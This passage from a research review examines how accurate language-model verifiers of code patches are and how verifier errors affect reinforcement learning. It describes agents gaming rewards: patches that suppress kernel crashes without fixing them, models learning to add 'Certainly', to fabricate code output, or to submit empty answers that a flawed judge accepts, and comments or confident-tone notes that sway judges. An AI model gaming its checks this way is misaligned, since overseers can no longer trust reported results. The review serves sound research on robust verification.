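The larger gap in the evidence is that we don't know how many of the 14 errors were false acceptances. Since the two classes are the same size, the Youden index is 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86 however the errors are split. But the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 14 errors were rejections of correct patches, to 14%, if they were all acceptances and one broken patch in seven received a reward. If the two error rates had the same ratio as on the hard pairs, about ten of the errors would be false acceptances, but that is only a guess because the hard pairs were selected differently.

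The labels are also uncertain by a similar amount. Under the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, the success rate of Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro falls from 77.4% to 65.4%, so roughly 15 of every 100 patches that pass the original tests would fail the stronger ones. A verifier that rejected such a patch for its flaw would be counted as wrong under the original tests, although a maintainer might agree with it. The semi-formal template discourages such verdicts by telling the model to consider only the existing tests. The 93% figure is therefore best read as a measure of how well the verifier predicts the results of those tests.

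### Where the remaining errors come from

Ugare and Chandra examined the errors that Opus made with the semi-formal prompt on the 200 agent patches and found three main causes.

The template required the verifier to trace the code, but the verifier sometimes assumed what a function did instead of following the call. This is the mistake from the Django example, and it can lead to a wrong verdict in either direction. The template evidently makes the mistake less common but doesn't prevent it.

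In other cases, the verifier had to guess how a third-party library behaves from its function names, because the dependencies were not installed and the library's source code was therefore not available. A developer could perhaps download the source of the right library versions, which should be easier than getting the whole project to run, but the paper does not report a test of this.

The verifier also found real differences between patches but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant to the tests, leading to false "equivalent" verdicts. Such errors are a risk when the template instructs the model to ignore differences that the tests do not exercise, because the model must judge which ones those are.

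A longer argument can make a wrong answer look more convincing. Ugare and Chandra saw this in a separate test with 15 questions about existing code. One question asked whether a program needed a particular check for a missing build directory. The semi-formal verifier traced five functions, found a case in which the directory could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. It missed later code that already handled that case. The steps it did trace were accurate, so a reader who checked each line would have found nothing wrong.

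Results from their other tasks suggest that the benefit of a template varies with the model and the task. On the 15 code questions, a semi-formal template raised Opus's score from 78% to 87%, while Sonnet stayed at about 84–85%. Both models also tried to find the faulty lines in Java projects from a failing test. With the template, Opus fully located 43 of 90 bugs within five guesses, up from 39, while Sonnet located 27, down from 28. Developers therefore can't count on a template to produce the seven-point gain that Sonnet showed on patches. The method may suit patch comparison because the tests give the model specific outcomes to predict.

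### Dependence on the tests

In both patch experiments, the verifier could read the fail-to-pass tests, which specify the inputs that matter and the output each should produce. It therefore had a much narrower question to answer than whether a patch is good. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that their method is limited to cases where such tests exist. They announce an extension to cases without them, but neither their paper nor the abstract of their June 2026 talk at PLDI, a programming languages conference, gives results for it.

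Many repositories that developers cannot build still have usable test files, since a merged pull request often includes new tests with the fix. A verifier could read these files without an environment, but it would not have the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that the template refers to, because those come from running the suite. It would have to work out which new tests fail without the fix and which old tests already passed. The 93% accuracy was measured on exercises where test runs had already determined both, so accuracy on unbuilt repositories could be lower.

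### A stricter judge for kernel patches

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, used a language model to compare patches for the Linux kernel with the developers' own fixes. Their benchmark contains 534 crashes found by an automated testing service. Even with the environment already set up, compiling the kernel and trying to reproduce the crash took about 19 minutes on average and cost an estimated 28 cents each time an agent tested a patch during its work. Nine calls to a language model would cost 3.6 cents, at the 0.4 cents assumed earlier for a 10,000-token call.

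The judge calls Google's Gemini 3 Flash nine times to decide whether a patch is equivalent to the developer's fix, and takes the majority answer. Its standard for equivalence is much stricter than equivalence modulo tests, because the two patches must have the same structure and logic and may differ only in details such as variable names.

To measure the judge's accuracy, Huang and colleagues obtained manual comparisons for 79 bugs from an earlier project. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 71 of them, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 81% to 95%). It missed 5 of the 25 patches that people considered equivalent (20%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 54 that they considered different (about 6%). With only 54 such patches, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. The kernel judge's Youden index is 0.74, almost the same as the semi-formal verifier's 0.76 on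 the hard pairs, but the semi-formal verifier wrongly accepts different patches at a higher rate than it misses equivalent ones.

The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash because it did best of four models on these same 79 bugs. The other three got 68 or 69 right, so choosing the best one may have made the reported accuracy slightly too high. Nine votes help less than one might expect. If each vote were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 98% of the time. An accuracy of 90% would correspond to independent votes that were each right only about 70% of the time. More likely, the votes share mistakes because they come from the same model reading the same patches, and extra votes cannot correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

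If used as a reward, the strict standard would miss many good patches, because a patch that repairs the fault differently from the developer would receive no reward. With Opus 4.5 as the agent, 74% of patches stopped the crash, but only 20% both stopped it and counted as equivalent to the developer's fix. Huang and colleagues treat these figures as upper and lower bounds on the share of valid patches.

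The crash test has the opposite weakness, because it also accepts patches that hide the fault, for instance by returning from the function before the faulty code runs. When the researchers let an agent test its patches as it worked, the share that stopped the crash rose from 58% to 75%, but the share equivalent to the developer's fix stayed at 15%. They conclude that some of the additional successes only suppressed the crash. Where the tests are this weak, comparing patches with the gold patch can catch bad ones that running the code would miss.

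*SWE-ABS* reports a higher agreement rate on a similar task. A language model judged whether small, deliberate changes to code altered its behaviour, and it matched human labels in 98 of 100 cases. Such a judge may be less accurate on agents' patches, because comparing two independently written patches is probably harder than assessing a single deliberate change.

### Memorised code and newer models

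The issues, fixes and tests in SWE-bench are public, and models may have seen them in training. Ugare and Chandra point out that their main conclusions rest on comparing prompts on the same model, so contamination should affect the prompts being compared equally. They also argue that the verifier has to explore the repository and cannot simply recall a solution.

The point about equal effects supports the gain from the template, as long as familiarity with the code helps both prompts to a similar degree. It does not support the absolute figure of 93%, which matters more to a developer who wants to use the verifier on unfamiliar code. A model can still use what it learned in training while exploring a repository. For example, a model familiar with Django might search for the date module's own `format` function, but might not run a similar search in an obscure project. Memorising the fix would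 give the verifier little advantage because it already receives the gold patch, but knowledge of the surrounding code and the libraries could help much more.

Huang and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing bugs fixed before and after the end of January 2025, the knowledge cut-off of Gemini 3 Pro. Over ten attempts per bug, an average of 16.7% of the model's patches were equivalent to the developer's fix for the 218 older bugs and 13.6% for the 316 newer ones. The two sets of bugs had similar patch sizes and covered many of the same parts of the kernel. The gap is consistent with some memorisation, but memorisation may affect judging patches differently from writing them. Neither group of researchers reports a similar split for a verifier's accuracy, which would be a useful check. All 79 bugs used to check the kernel judge come from a benchmark that predates the cut-off.

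Ugare and Chandra tested two models, both from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication with newer ones. They suggest training a model to follow the template without a long prompt. The closest published work is by Zeng and colleagues, who trained a verifier on transcripts of a teacher model exploring repositories and judging patches. They kept only the transcripts whose verdict matched the test result. This removes wrong verdicts but can keep transcripts that reach the right verdict despite a false step in the reasoning.

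Newer models may trace code more reliably, but they still need to read the relevant code and tests. When Li gave GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, only the issue and the patch, it accepted a median of 40% of failing patches across 35 agents.

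## How much accuracy is lost without the gold patch or the tests?

Most open issues have no tests for the fix and no gold patch, because nobody has fixed them yet. A verifier then has only the issue, the generated patch and perhaps the repository. With a gold patch and tests to read, Ugare and Chandra's verifier judged 93% of patches correctly. Without them, the best evidence suggests an accuracy of about 80% on real repositories, an estimate based on a checklist method's scores. The two figures come from different patches and models, so the gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost.

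### Scoring patches against a checklist

Raghavendra and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, published the checklist method, Agentic Rubrics, in January 2026. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 30 turns to explore the repository as it stood before the fix. It could read the existing tests but not the hidden ones, the gold patch or the Git history. It then wrote a checklist, usually of about 20 criteria, in four groups:

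- File change: the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch does not weaken tests or make broad, unrelated changes.
- Runtime: the code should behave as intended and avoid obvious errors when it runs.

GPT-5 read the issue, the checklist and the final patch, and marked each criterion as met or not met. The patch with the highest weighted share of met criteria was chosen. The table shows the percentage of issues for which the chosen patch passed the real tests, when each agent model made 16 attempts. The figures for random choice also give the percentage of attempts that were correct.

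| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to a patch that an agent wrote | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Direct rating from the issue and patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Real tests | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist achieved roughly 60% of the possible improvement over random choice. Direct rating, which needs no repository, achieved 40–50%. The checklist led by about 20 issues out of 500 for each model. This lead is modest, since each percentage has a standard error of about two points, but it appears with both agents.

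Raghavendra and colleagues also had Sonnet write checklists from the issue text alone. For one parser issue, Sonnet's criterion was that the patch should target the code that handles relational operators. When it could read the repository, it specified a `visit_Compare` method in a particular class, which is much easier to check. Without repository access, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below direct rating, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder, which was still 2.6 points above direct rating. The 1.4-point drop amounts to seven issues and could easily be chance, so the evidence that reading the repository helps is weaker than the method's name suggests.

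The choice of model to write the checklist matters more than the choice of grader. When checklists were used to choose among Qwen3-Coder's attempts, the chosen patches resolved about 54% of issues with checklists from the strongest models and about 43% with those from Qwen3-32B, which is not far above random choice. Across graders, the rate ranged only from 52.6% with GPT-5-mini to 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. A checklist cost 24.5 cents per issue and grading cost 0.3 cents per patch. With 16 attempts per issue, this comes to 1.8 cents per patch, about a tenth of the price estimated earlier for a semi-formal check.

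The scores also separate passing from failing patches fairly well, with an AUC of 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's attempts. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing ones often scored 0.4 to 0.5 but varied widely. However, the maintainers' patches averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's checklists, partly because some criteria prescribed where the edit should go. A strict cut-off would therefore reject some fixes that the maintainers merged.

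Some low scores for passing patches reflect real weaknesses. In one Matplotlib issue, saving a figure crashed because the library passed `None` to code that expected a renderer, the object that draws the figure. Qwen3-32B's patch, which returned an empty bounding box whenever the renderer was missing, passed the tests but scored low on the checklist. In a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 classed 54% of the checklist failures on passing patches as useful criticism and 46% as faults of the checklist, such as criteria that were too specific. GPT-5 was judging its own grades, so people might have classed fewer of these failures as useful.

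### Why choosing is easier than accepting or rejecting

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the checklist for choosing among attempts, but not for the harder task of deciding whether a single patch is correct. Suppose a language model that evaluates code (often called a judge) gives a correct patch 0.6 and an incorrect one 0.4 on one issue, and gives a correct patch 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.7 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off classifies all four patches correctly, because the incorrect patch with 0.7 scored higher than the correct one with 0.6. Comparing patches for the same issue cancels out anything that raises or lowers all of that issue's scores, such as a vague description.

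Choosing is easier even without this effect, because the judge has evidence about two patches and knows that one of them is correct. In a standard statistical model, the scores of correct and incorrect patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, and their means lie *d* standard deviations apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the probabilities of being right are

choosing from a random pair: Φ(*d*/√2)

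judging one patch with the best cut-off, when half are correct: Φ(*d*/2).

The AUC is the probability that a verifier scores a random correct patch above a random incorrect one. The checklist's AUC of 0.886 gives a *d* of about 1.7, which implies a Youden index of 0.61 and the accuracy of about 80% on single patches estimated above. Real scores are not normally distributed, so the true accuracy could differ by several points. The implied false acceptance rate is about 20%, half the median that Li found for a judge with only the issue and the patch. With only 22.6% of attempts correct, as for Qwen3-32B, nearly half of the patches that such a verifier accepted would still be wrong.

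*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how well LLM judges choose between programs. It has 5,352 pairs built from programming-competition problems. In most pairs, the judge reads the problem and two programs, one that passes all the tests and one that fails at least one. It sees no reference solution or tests. In the other 840 pairs, it has to pick the correct test case instead. Random guessing would be right half the time.

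Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of 26 judges, scoring 82% when judging written code, 85% for code repairs and 79% for test cases. Models that don't reason at length before answering averaged below 60%. In the statistical model above, 82% on pairs corresponds to 74% on single programs. All 26 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly but only about 70–73% of its own, perhaps because a stronger coding model makes subtler mistakes. In sets of five attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one only 42% of the time.

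Scoring each program separately on a scale from one to five worked worse than direct comparison, mainly because such a coarse scale produced many ties. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in 47%. Breaking the ties by coin toss would raise its accuracy to 69%, compared with 77% for direct comparison. A score based on the probability of "yes" would avoid these ties.

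Splitting the judgement into smaller questions can also produce ties. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested MARCH, a method in which one agent forms an opinion of a program, another turns the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims. The program with more confirmed claims wins. On pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*, small Qwen models chose correctly 73.4% of the time when asked directly but only 20.7% with MARCH, which usually declared a tie. In about three-quarters of comparisons, MARCH asked the same questions about both programs, and the checking agent agreed with 81% of claims overall.

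Aly and colleagues conclude that the evidence has to differ between the two candidates. The questions may not have to differ. Raghavendra and colleagues applied one checklist to all 16 patches, but a bad patch can fail it because its criteria describe what a good fix should do. MARCH, by contrast, derives its claims from an opinion of the program under review, so a mistaken opinion can produce claims that are easy to confirm.

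### Correct code that judges reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested single verdicts on short Python functions. For each of more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, they paired a correct solution with a buggy one, so half the functions were correct. The judge read only the task description and the function. One prompt asked for just a verdict, another for a verdict and then an explanation, and the longest for a verdict followed by an explanation and a corrected version if the verdict was "no".

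The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. The Youden indices are calculated from the two error rates.

| Model and prompt | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% | 0.27 |
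| Sonnet 4.5, verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0.71 |
| Sonnet 4.5, with explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% | 0.65 |
| Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% | 0.63 |

Jin and Chen use the term "overcorrection" for rejecting correct code. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught four more buggy functions than with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. The effect was much smaller for Sonnet. It also varied with what the prompt asked for. Asking Mistral Small, an open model, for an explanation lowered its false rejection rate from 36% to 31%, while asking for a fix raised it to 49%. The paper reports two false rejection rates for Sonnet with the longest prompt on the same benchmark, first 36% and later 46%, so differences of a few points between prompts may be noise.

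The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations the judge gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the judge claimed that the algorithm was faulty or incomplete, often without giving an input that would show the fault. In another 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% it claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some rejections may have been reasonable, since a short description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one of them.

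Even when Sonnet correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval function, its explanation named the right type of bug only 65% of the time. This figure comes from using GPT-4o to compare the explanations with the known bugs.

Jin and Chen cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16% by running code. When a judge rejected a function and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on generated ones. But a developer who can run a task's tests has little need for the judge.

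### Why more detailed prompts helped in one study and hurt in another

Ugare and Chandra's semi-formal template is far more elaborate than any of these prompts, yet it cut false rejections on their hard pairs from 22 in 100 to 7 in 100. Differences between the models cannot fully explain the contrast, because Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies, gained seven points from the template on agent patches but lost slightly from the longer prompts on HumanEval.

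Task size may explain part of the template's benefit. In a repository, the template pushes the model to look up code it has not yet seen, but a short function is already in the prompt. Task size does not explain the false rejections, since a ten-line function is easier to read than a repository.

The order of the answer is a more likely cause. Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot improve the verdict. However, the instruction to correct the function if necessary is in the prompt from the start, and this could suggest that something is wrong with the function. The semi-formal template puts the evidence, including any counterexample, before the verdict.

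The tests also limit what counts as a fault. A judge with only a description has to decide what the code should do and can invent requirements. Jin and Chen's results on MBPP, another of their benchmarks, fit this explanation. MBPP usually describes a task in one sentence, while HumanEval's descriptions often include examples. With the shortest prompt, Sonnet rejected 58.5% of the correct functions on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval. Neither paper separates the effect of the template from that of the reference. Running the semi-formal template on the same patches without the gold patch and tests would do so.

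A language-model judge that has the gold patch but not the tests may still reject correct patches. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of fixes for security vulnerabilities, two language-model judges agreed with test results in 76–81% of cases. They sometimes rejected working patches because the code differed from the gold patch.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the bug report and gold patch for each of 50 bugs at Google into a checklist of requirements. Developers then edited 44 of the 50 checklists, in some cases to remove requirements that only the gold patch would meet. The same model judged 115 patches using the bug report and the checklist, without the repository. All 115 had already passed the test that exposed the bug. The model's verdicts were compared with the consensus of three developers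 on whether each patch was valid.

The judge accepted 93% of the valid patches, and 65% of the patches it accepted were valid. These figures and the reported agreement statistic imply that about 38% of the patches were valid and that the judge accepted about 31% of the invalid ones. Among the 81 patches on which the developers had agreed from the start, the implied share of invalid patches accepted is about 17%. The judge rarely rejected valid patches, but it accepted many invalid ones that had already passed a test.

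People also agree more when they share a standard. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three developers who used their own criteria had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three others who shared one checklist per bug scored 0.66. So part of the accuracy lost without a reference comes from uncertainty about what the patch should do, which a better model might not remove.

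### Irrelevant cues in the prompt

A judge can also change its verdict on the same two programs when their order is swapped. In *CodeJudgeBench*, swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed little. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with developers' preferences on 57.5% of code completions. Agreement fell to 46.6% when an answer counted only if the model chose the same completion in both orders.

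Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested twelve such influences on the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*. Besides changing the order, they added notes about the two programs to the judge's prompt. In one note, they described the first program's author as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on the repair task.

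| Note about the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 49.3% |
| Confident tone | 93.0% | 12.7% |
| Long and detailed | 51.2% | 61.7% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program about 90% of the time, almost regardless of the code. Averaging over both orders would hide most of this bias, because average accuracy only falls from 58% to 53%. Repeating the question would not reveal it either, because the judge gave the same answer both times in 87% of cases with the note, compared with 66% without it.

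The other small model, Qwen3-4B, was less extreme. A note calling the first program a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74% to 84% when that program was correct, and lowered it from 80% to 68% when the program was not. These figures cover only the cases, fewer than half, in which the model gave a usable answer.

Zhao and colleagues report similar effects for a GPT model, but those results need an explanation before anyone relies on them. In all 36 overall figures, the GPT model's accuracy equals that of Qwen3-4B plus a fixed amount for each task: 12.48 points for writing code, 8.50 for repairing it and 19.03 for test cases. Separate measurements would not differ by the same amount to the second decimal place every time. The audit therefore provides good evidence about two small models but little evidence about large ones.

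Misleading cues can affect larger models too. In the July 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues report that all the models they tested were sensitive to changes such as renamed variables and misleading comments. Coding agents write the comments in their own patches, so those comments could mislead a verifier. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning from their grader to keep it from swaying the score, but the grader still read any comments in the patch. Removing comments, however, lowered judges' accuracy in *CodeJudgeBench* by about one point on average.

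## How much verifier error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can make progress with a verifier that is often wrong, as long as its errors are random. If the agent can learn to produce patches that the verifier wrongly accepts, even an error that is rare at first can ruin training. The published experiments do not establish an accuracy above which a verifier is safe, so the 93% accuracy that Ugare and Chandra report does not show whether their verifier is good enough.

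### How errors weaken the reward

Suppose the reward is 1 when the verifier accepts a patch and 0 when it rejects it. The average reward for a correct patch is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and the average reward for an incorrect patch is the false acceptance rate. The gap between them is the Youden index:

J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate.

Suppose a patch receives a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. With a perfect verifier, the gap between the average rewards of correct and incorrect patches is 1. If the verifier wrongly rejects 7% of correct patches and wrongly accepts 7% of incorrect ones, the gap is 0.86, so training still favours correct patches, but less strongly. If the gap is below zero, incorrect patches receive more reward on average, and training makes the agent worse.

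GRPO's normalisation (subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation) cancels whatever correct and incorrect patches earn equally. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct patches over incorrect ones then becomes

J / √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the share of patches that the verifier accepts. The formula describes large groups. The division changes the size of each update but does not remove the errors, so the trainer needs more rollouts to average them out. If *p* is the true share of correct patches, the number of rollouts grows by a factor of roughly

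*q*(1 − *q*) / (J² × *p*(1 − *p*)).

### Hard tasks and wrong rewards

The table is based on the assumptions that the verifier's errors are random and that the 14 errors behind the 93% figure are split evenly between correct and incorrect patches. With an even split, the verifier accepts 93% of correct patches and 7% of incorrect ones.

| Share of patches that are correct | Share of accepted patches that are correct | Rollouts needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
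|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 60% | 2.0 times |
| 5% | 41% | 2.9 times |

In the last row, 2,000 patches would include 100 correct ones, of which the verifier accepts 93, and 1,900 incorrect ones, of which it accepts 133. Most rewards therefore go to incorrect patches. Training can still succeed, because a correct patch is 13 times as likely to earn a reward as an incorrect one. The share of accepted patches that are correct depends heavily on how the 14 errors split between false acceptances and false rejections. In the last row, it would be only 27% if all 14 were false acceptances and 100% if all were false rejections.

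False acceptances are a particular problem in groups where all eight rollouts fail. Tests would give all eight the same reward, so the group would produce no update. A verifier with a 7% false acceptance rate, however, accepts at least one of the eight patches with probability 1 − 0.93⁸, or 44%. When this happens, it usually accepts exactly one, and that broken patch then has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each working patch in a group where two of eight pass. Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all equal, but this filter would keep a group with one false acceptance.

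Such groups are common on hard issues. If the agent solves an issue in one attempt out of 20, 66% of its groups contain no correct patch and 34% contain at least one. About 29% of all groups would then produce an update based entirely on the verifier's mistakes.

These calculations assume that the verifier's errors on the eight rollouts are independent, which is unlikely when all eight patches address the same issue. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers to maths problems, scored by rule-based checkers, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. Part of this correlation may arise because some problems are harder to check than others.

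If false acceptances of patches were equally correlated, about 17% of groups in which every patch is wrong would contain at least one false acceptance, instead of 44%, under a standard model for correlated events (the beta-binomial). But the affected groups would contain more false acceptances and would tend to come from the same issues each time, so averaging over more rollouts for those issues would not remove the errors.

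### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real tests and then flipped some of the results at random, with five training runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

| Youden index | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
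|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fit the theory well, including the collapse below zero. Interpolating between the top two rows suggests that a verifier with an index of 0.86 and random errors would keep almost nine-tenths of the improvement. Rad and colleagues also argue that random errors slow training without changing its final result. Their runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so the results don't show whether the models trained with errors would have caught up.

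Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The errors weaken the reward but leave the penalty at full strength. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, but their theory predicts the same effect when it is included.

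How much accuracy models lose to verifier errors depends on the penalty weight. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a model that starts at 10% accuracy with a penalty weight of 1 would settle at 45% with perfect rewards and 39% with 7% errors of each kind. With a weight of 0.1, it would settle near 100% in both cases.

The two settings with an index of 0.3 suggest that false acceptance does more harm than false rejection. Rad and colleagues cite their theory in support, but the relevant result suggests the opposite. In that result, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if there are no false rejections, but only as the inverse of training time if there are some.

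The experiment and the theory probably describe different stages of training. The theoretical result applies to the end of training, when nearly all solutions are correct, whereas the models in the experiment never solved more than about a fifth of the problems. When 12.8% of solutions are correct, the rollout formula above gives a factor of 3.7 for the verifier that only makes false rejections and 19 for the one that only makes false acceptances. The order reverses once more than half of the solutions are correct. False acceptances are therefore more harmful than false rejections for an agent working on hard issues.

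Errors can also do less damage when they affect a whole group at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed every test result in a random share of the groups. With correct rewards, the average test score was 89.0 out of 100. Reversing 20% of groups kept the score within one point of that (95% confidence interval: 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better), and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points.

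Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished at 86.3 with individual reversals and 88.3 with group reversals. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but correctly scored groups outnumber reversed ones, so the average update still points the right way. A real verifier is unlikely to reverse whole groups like this, since it would have to score every broken patch for an issue higher one time and every working patch higher the next.

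Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for some training questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the index at that error rate is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

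In another experiment, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have an index of zero, which should give no improvement. The model may have seen the benchmark in training, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Other researchers attribute the gain to a side effect of clipping, which limits the size of each training update. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so some of the apparent robustness may be specific to those models.

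### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

Most language-model verifiers err systematically: they misjudge particular kinds of patch, and usually repeat the mistake on patches of the same kind. Suppose a verifier is right about every patch except those with a certain comment, which it always accepts, and that 1% of an agent's broken patches contain the comment. Its Youden index is 0.99. On an issue that the agent solves 5% of the time, adding the comment raises the average reward from about 5% to 100%. Training will favour the comment, and once every patch contains it, the verifier accepts them all and its index is zero. If the errors were random, the agent could not make a broken patch more likely to be accepted without fixing it.

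Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built specific faults into the answer checker. Systematic false rejections mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved.

Systematic false acceptances were much worse. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". With the "Certainly" checker, the models learned to begin with that word and then mostly did the sums correctly, but they stopped improving because every answer already earned a reward. With the "python" checker, they wrote code they could not run and made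 up its output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage, before training, of answers containing a given phrase. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if its answers were worse than average. If they were better than average, accuracy usually levelled off too early. Rare phrases with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

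The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models performed after training. In one version, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true one. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept errors on only one side of the true answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate, depending on the side. They conclude that neither the overall error rate nor the Youden index can predict the result of training when errors are systematic.

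These faults were artificial, and arithmetic is much simpler than repairing software. Plesner and colleagues ran an experiment closer to execution-free verification, in which a language model read a short Python function and predicted whether it would pass each test. Training with Qwen3-30B-A3B's predictions gave a peak score of 87.1, compared with 90.0 when they ran the tests. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the verifier, the score peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the verifier's rewards kept rising.

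Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the small verifier was less often right when it accepted a result. This is consistent with a model learning to exploit the small verifier's mistakes, although the researchers did only one run with each verifier and did not identify a specific exploit.

Other judges have failed more completely. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. A developer can easily reject empty patches. It would be harder to screen out patches that exploit the guesses Ugare and Chandra's verifier makes about library functions, because an agent could earn rewards by calling functions whose names sounded right.

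Some persistent errors harm training even though the agent cannot exploit them. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that randomly reversed rewards are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which usually give the same verdict every time. They replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These results do not contradict the studies that found high tolerance, because those studies used errors that changed between encounters with the same problem.

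### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, there is a simple way to make the average reward correct. The average reward for a patch is the false acceptance rate plus J if the patch is correct, and the false acceptance rate alone if it is not. The corrected reward is therefore

(reward − false acceptance rate) / J.

For the verifier with 7% errors of each kind, the corrected reward would be (1 − 0.07) / 0.86, or 1.08, for an accepted patch and −0.08 for a rejected one. Correct patches would then receive 1 on average and incorrect ones 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction exactly, so the correction has to come after normalisation. If the error rates are the same for every issue, it then has nearly the same effect as changing the learning rate. The correction also magnifies random variation when the divisor J, 0.86 here, is small.

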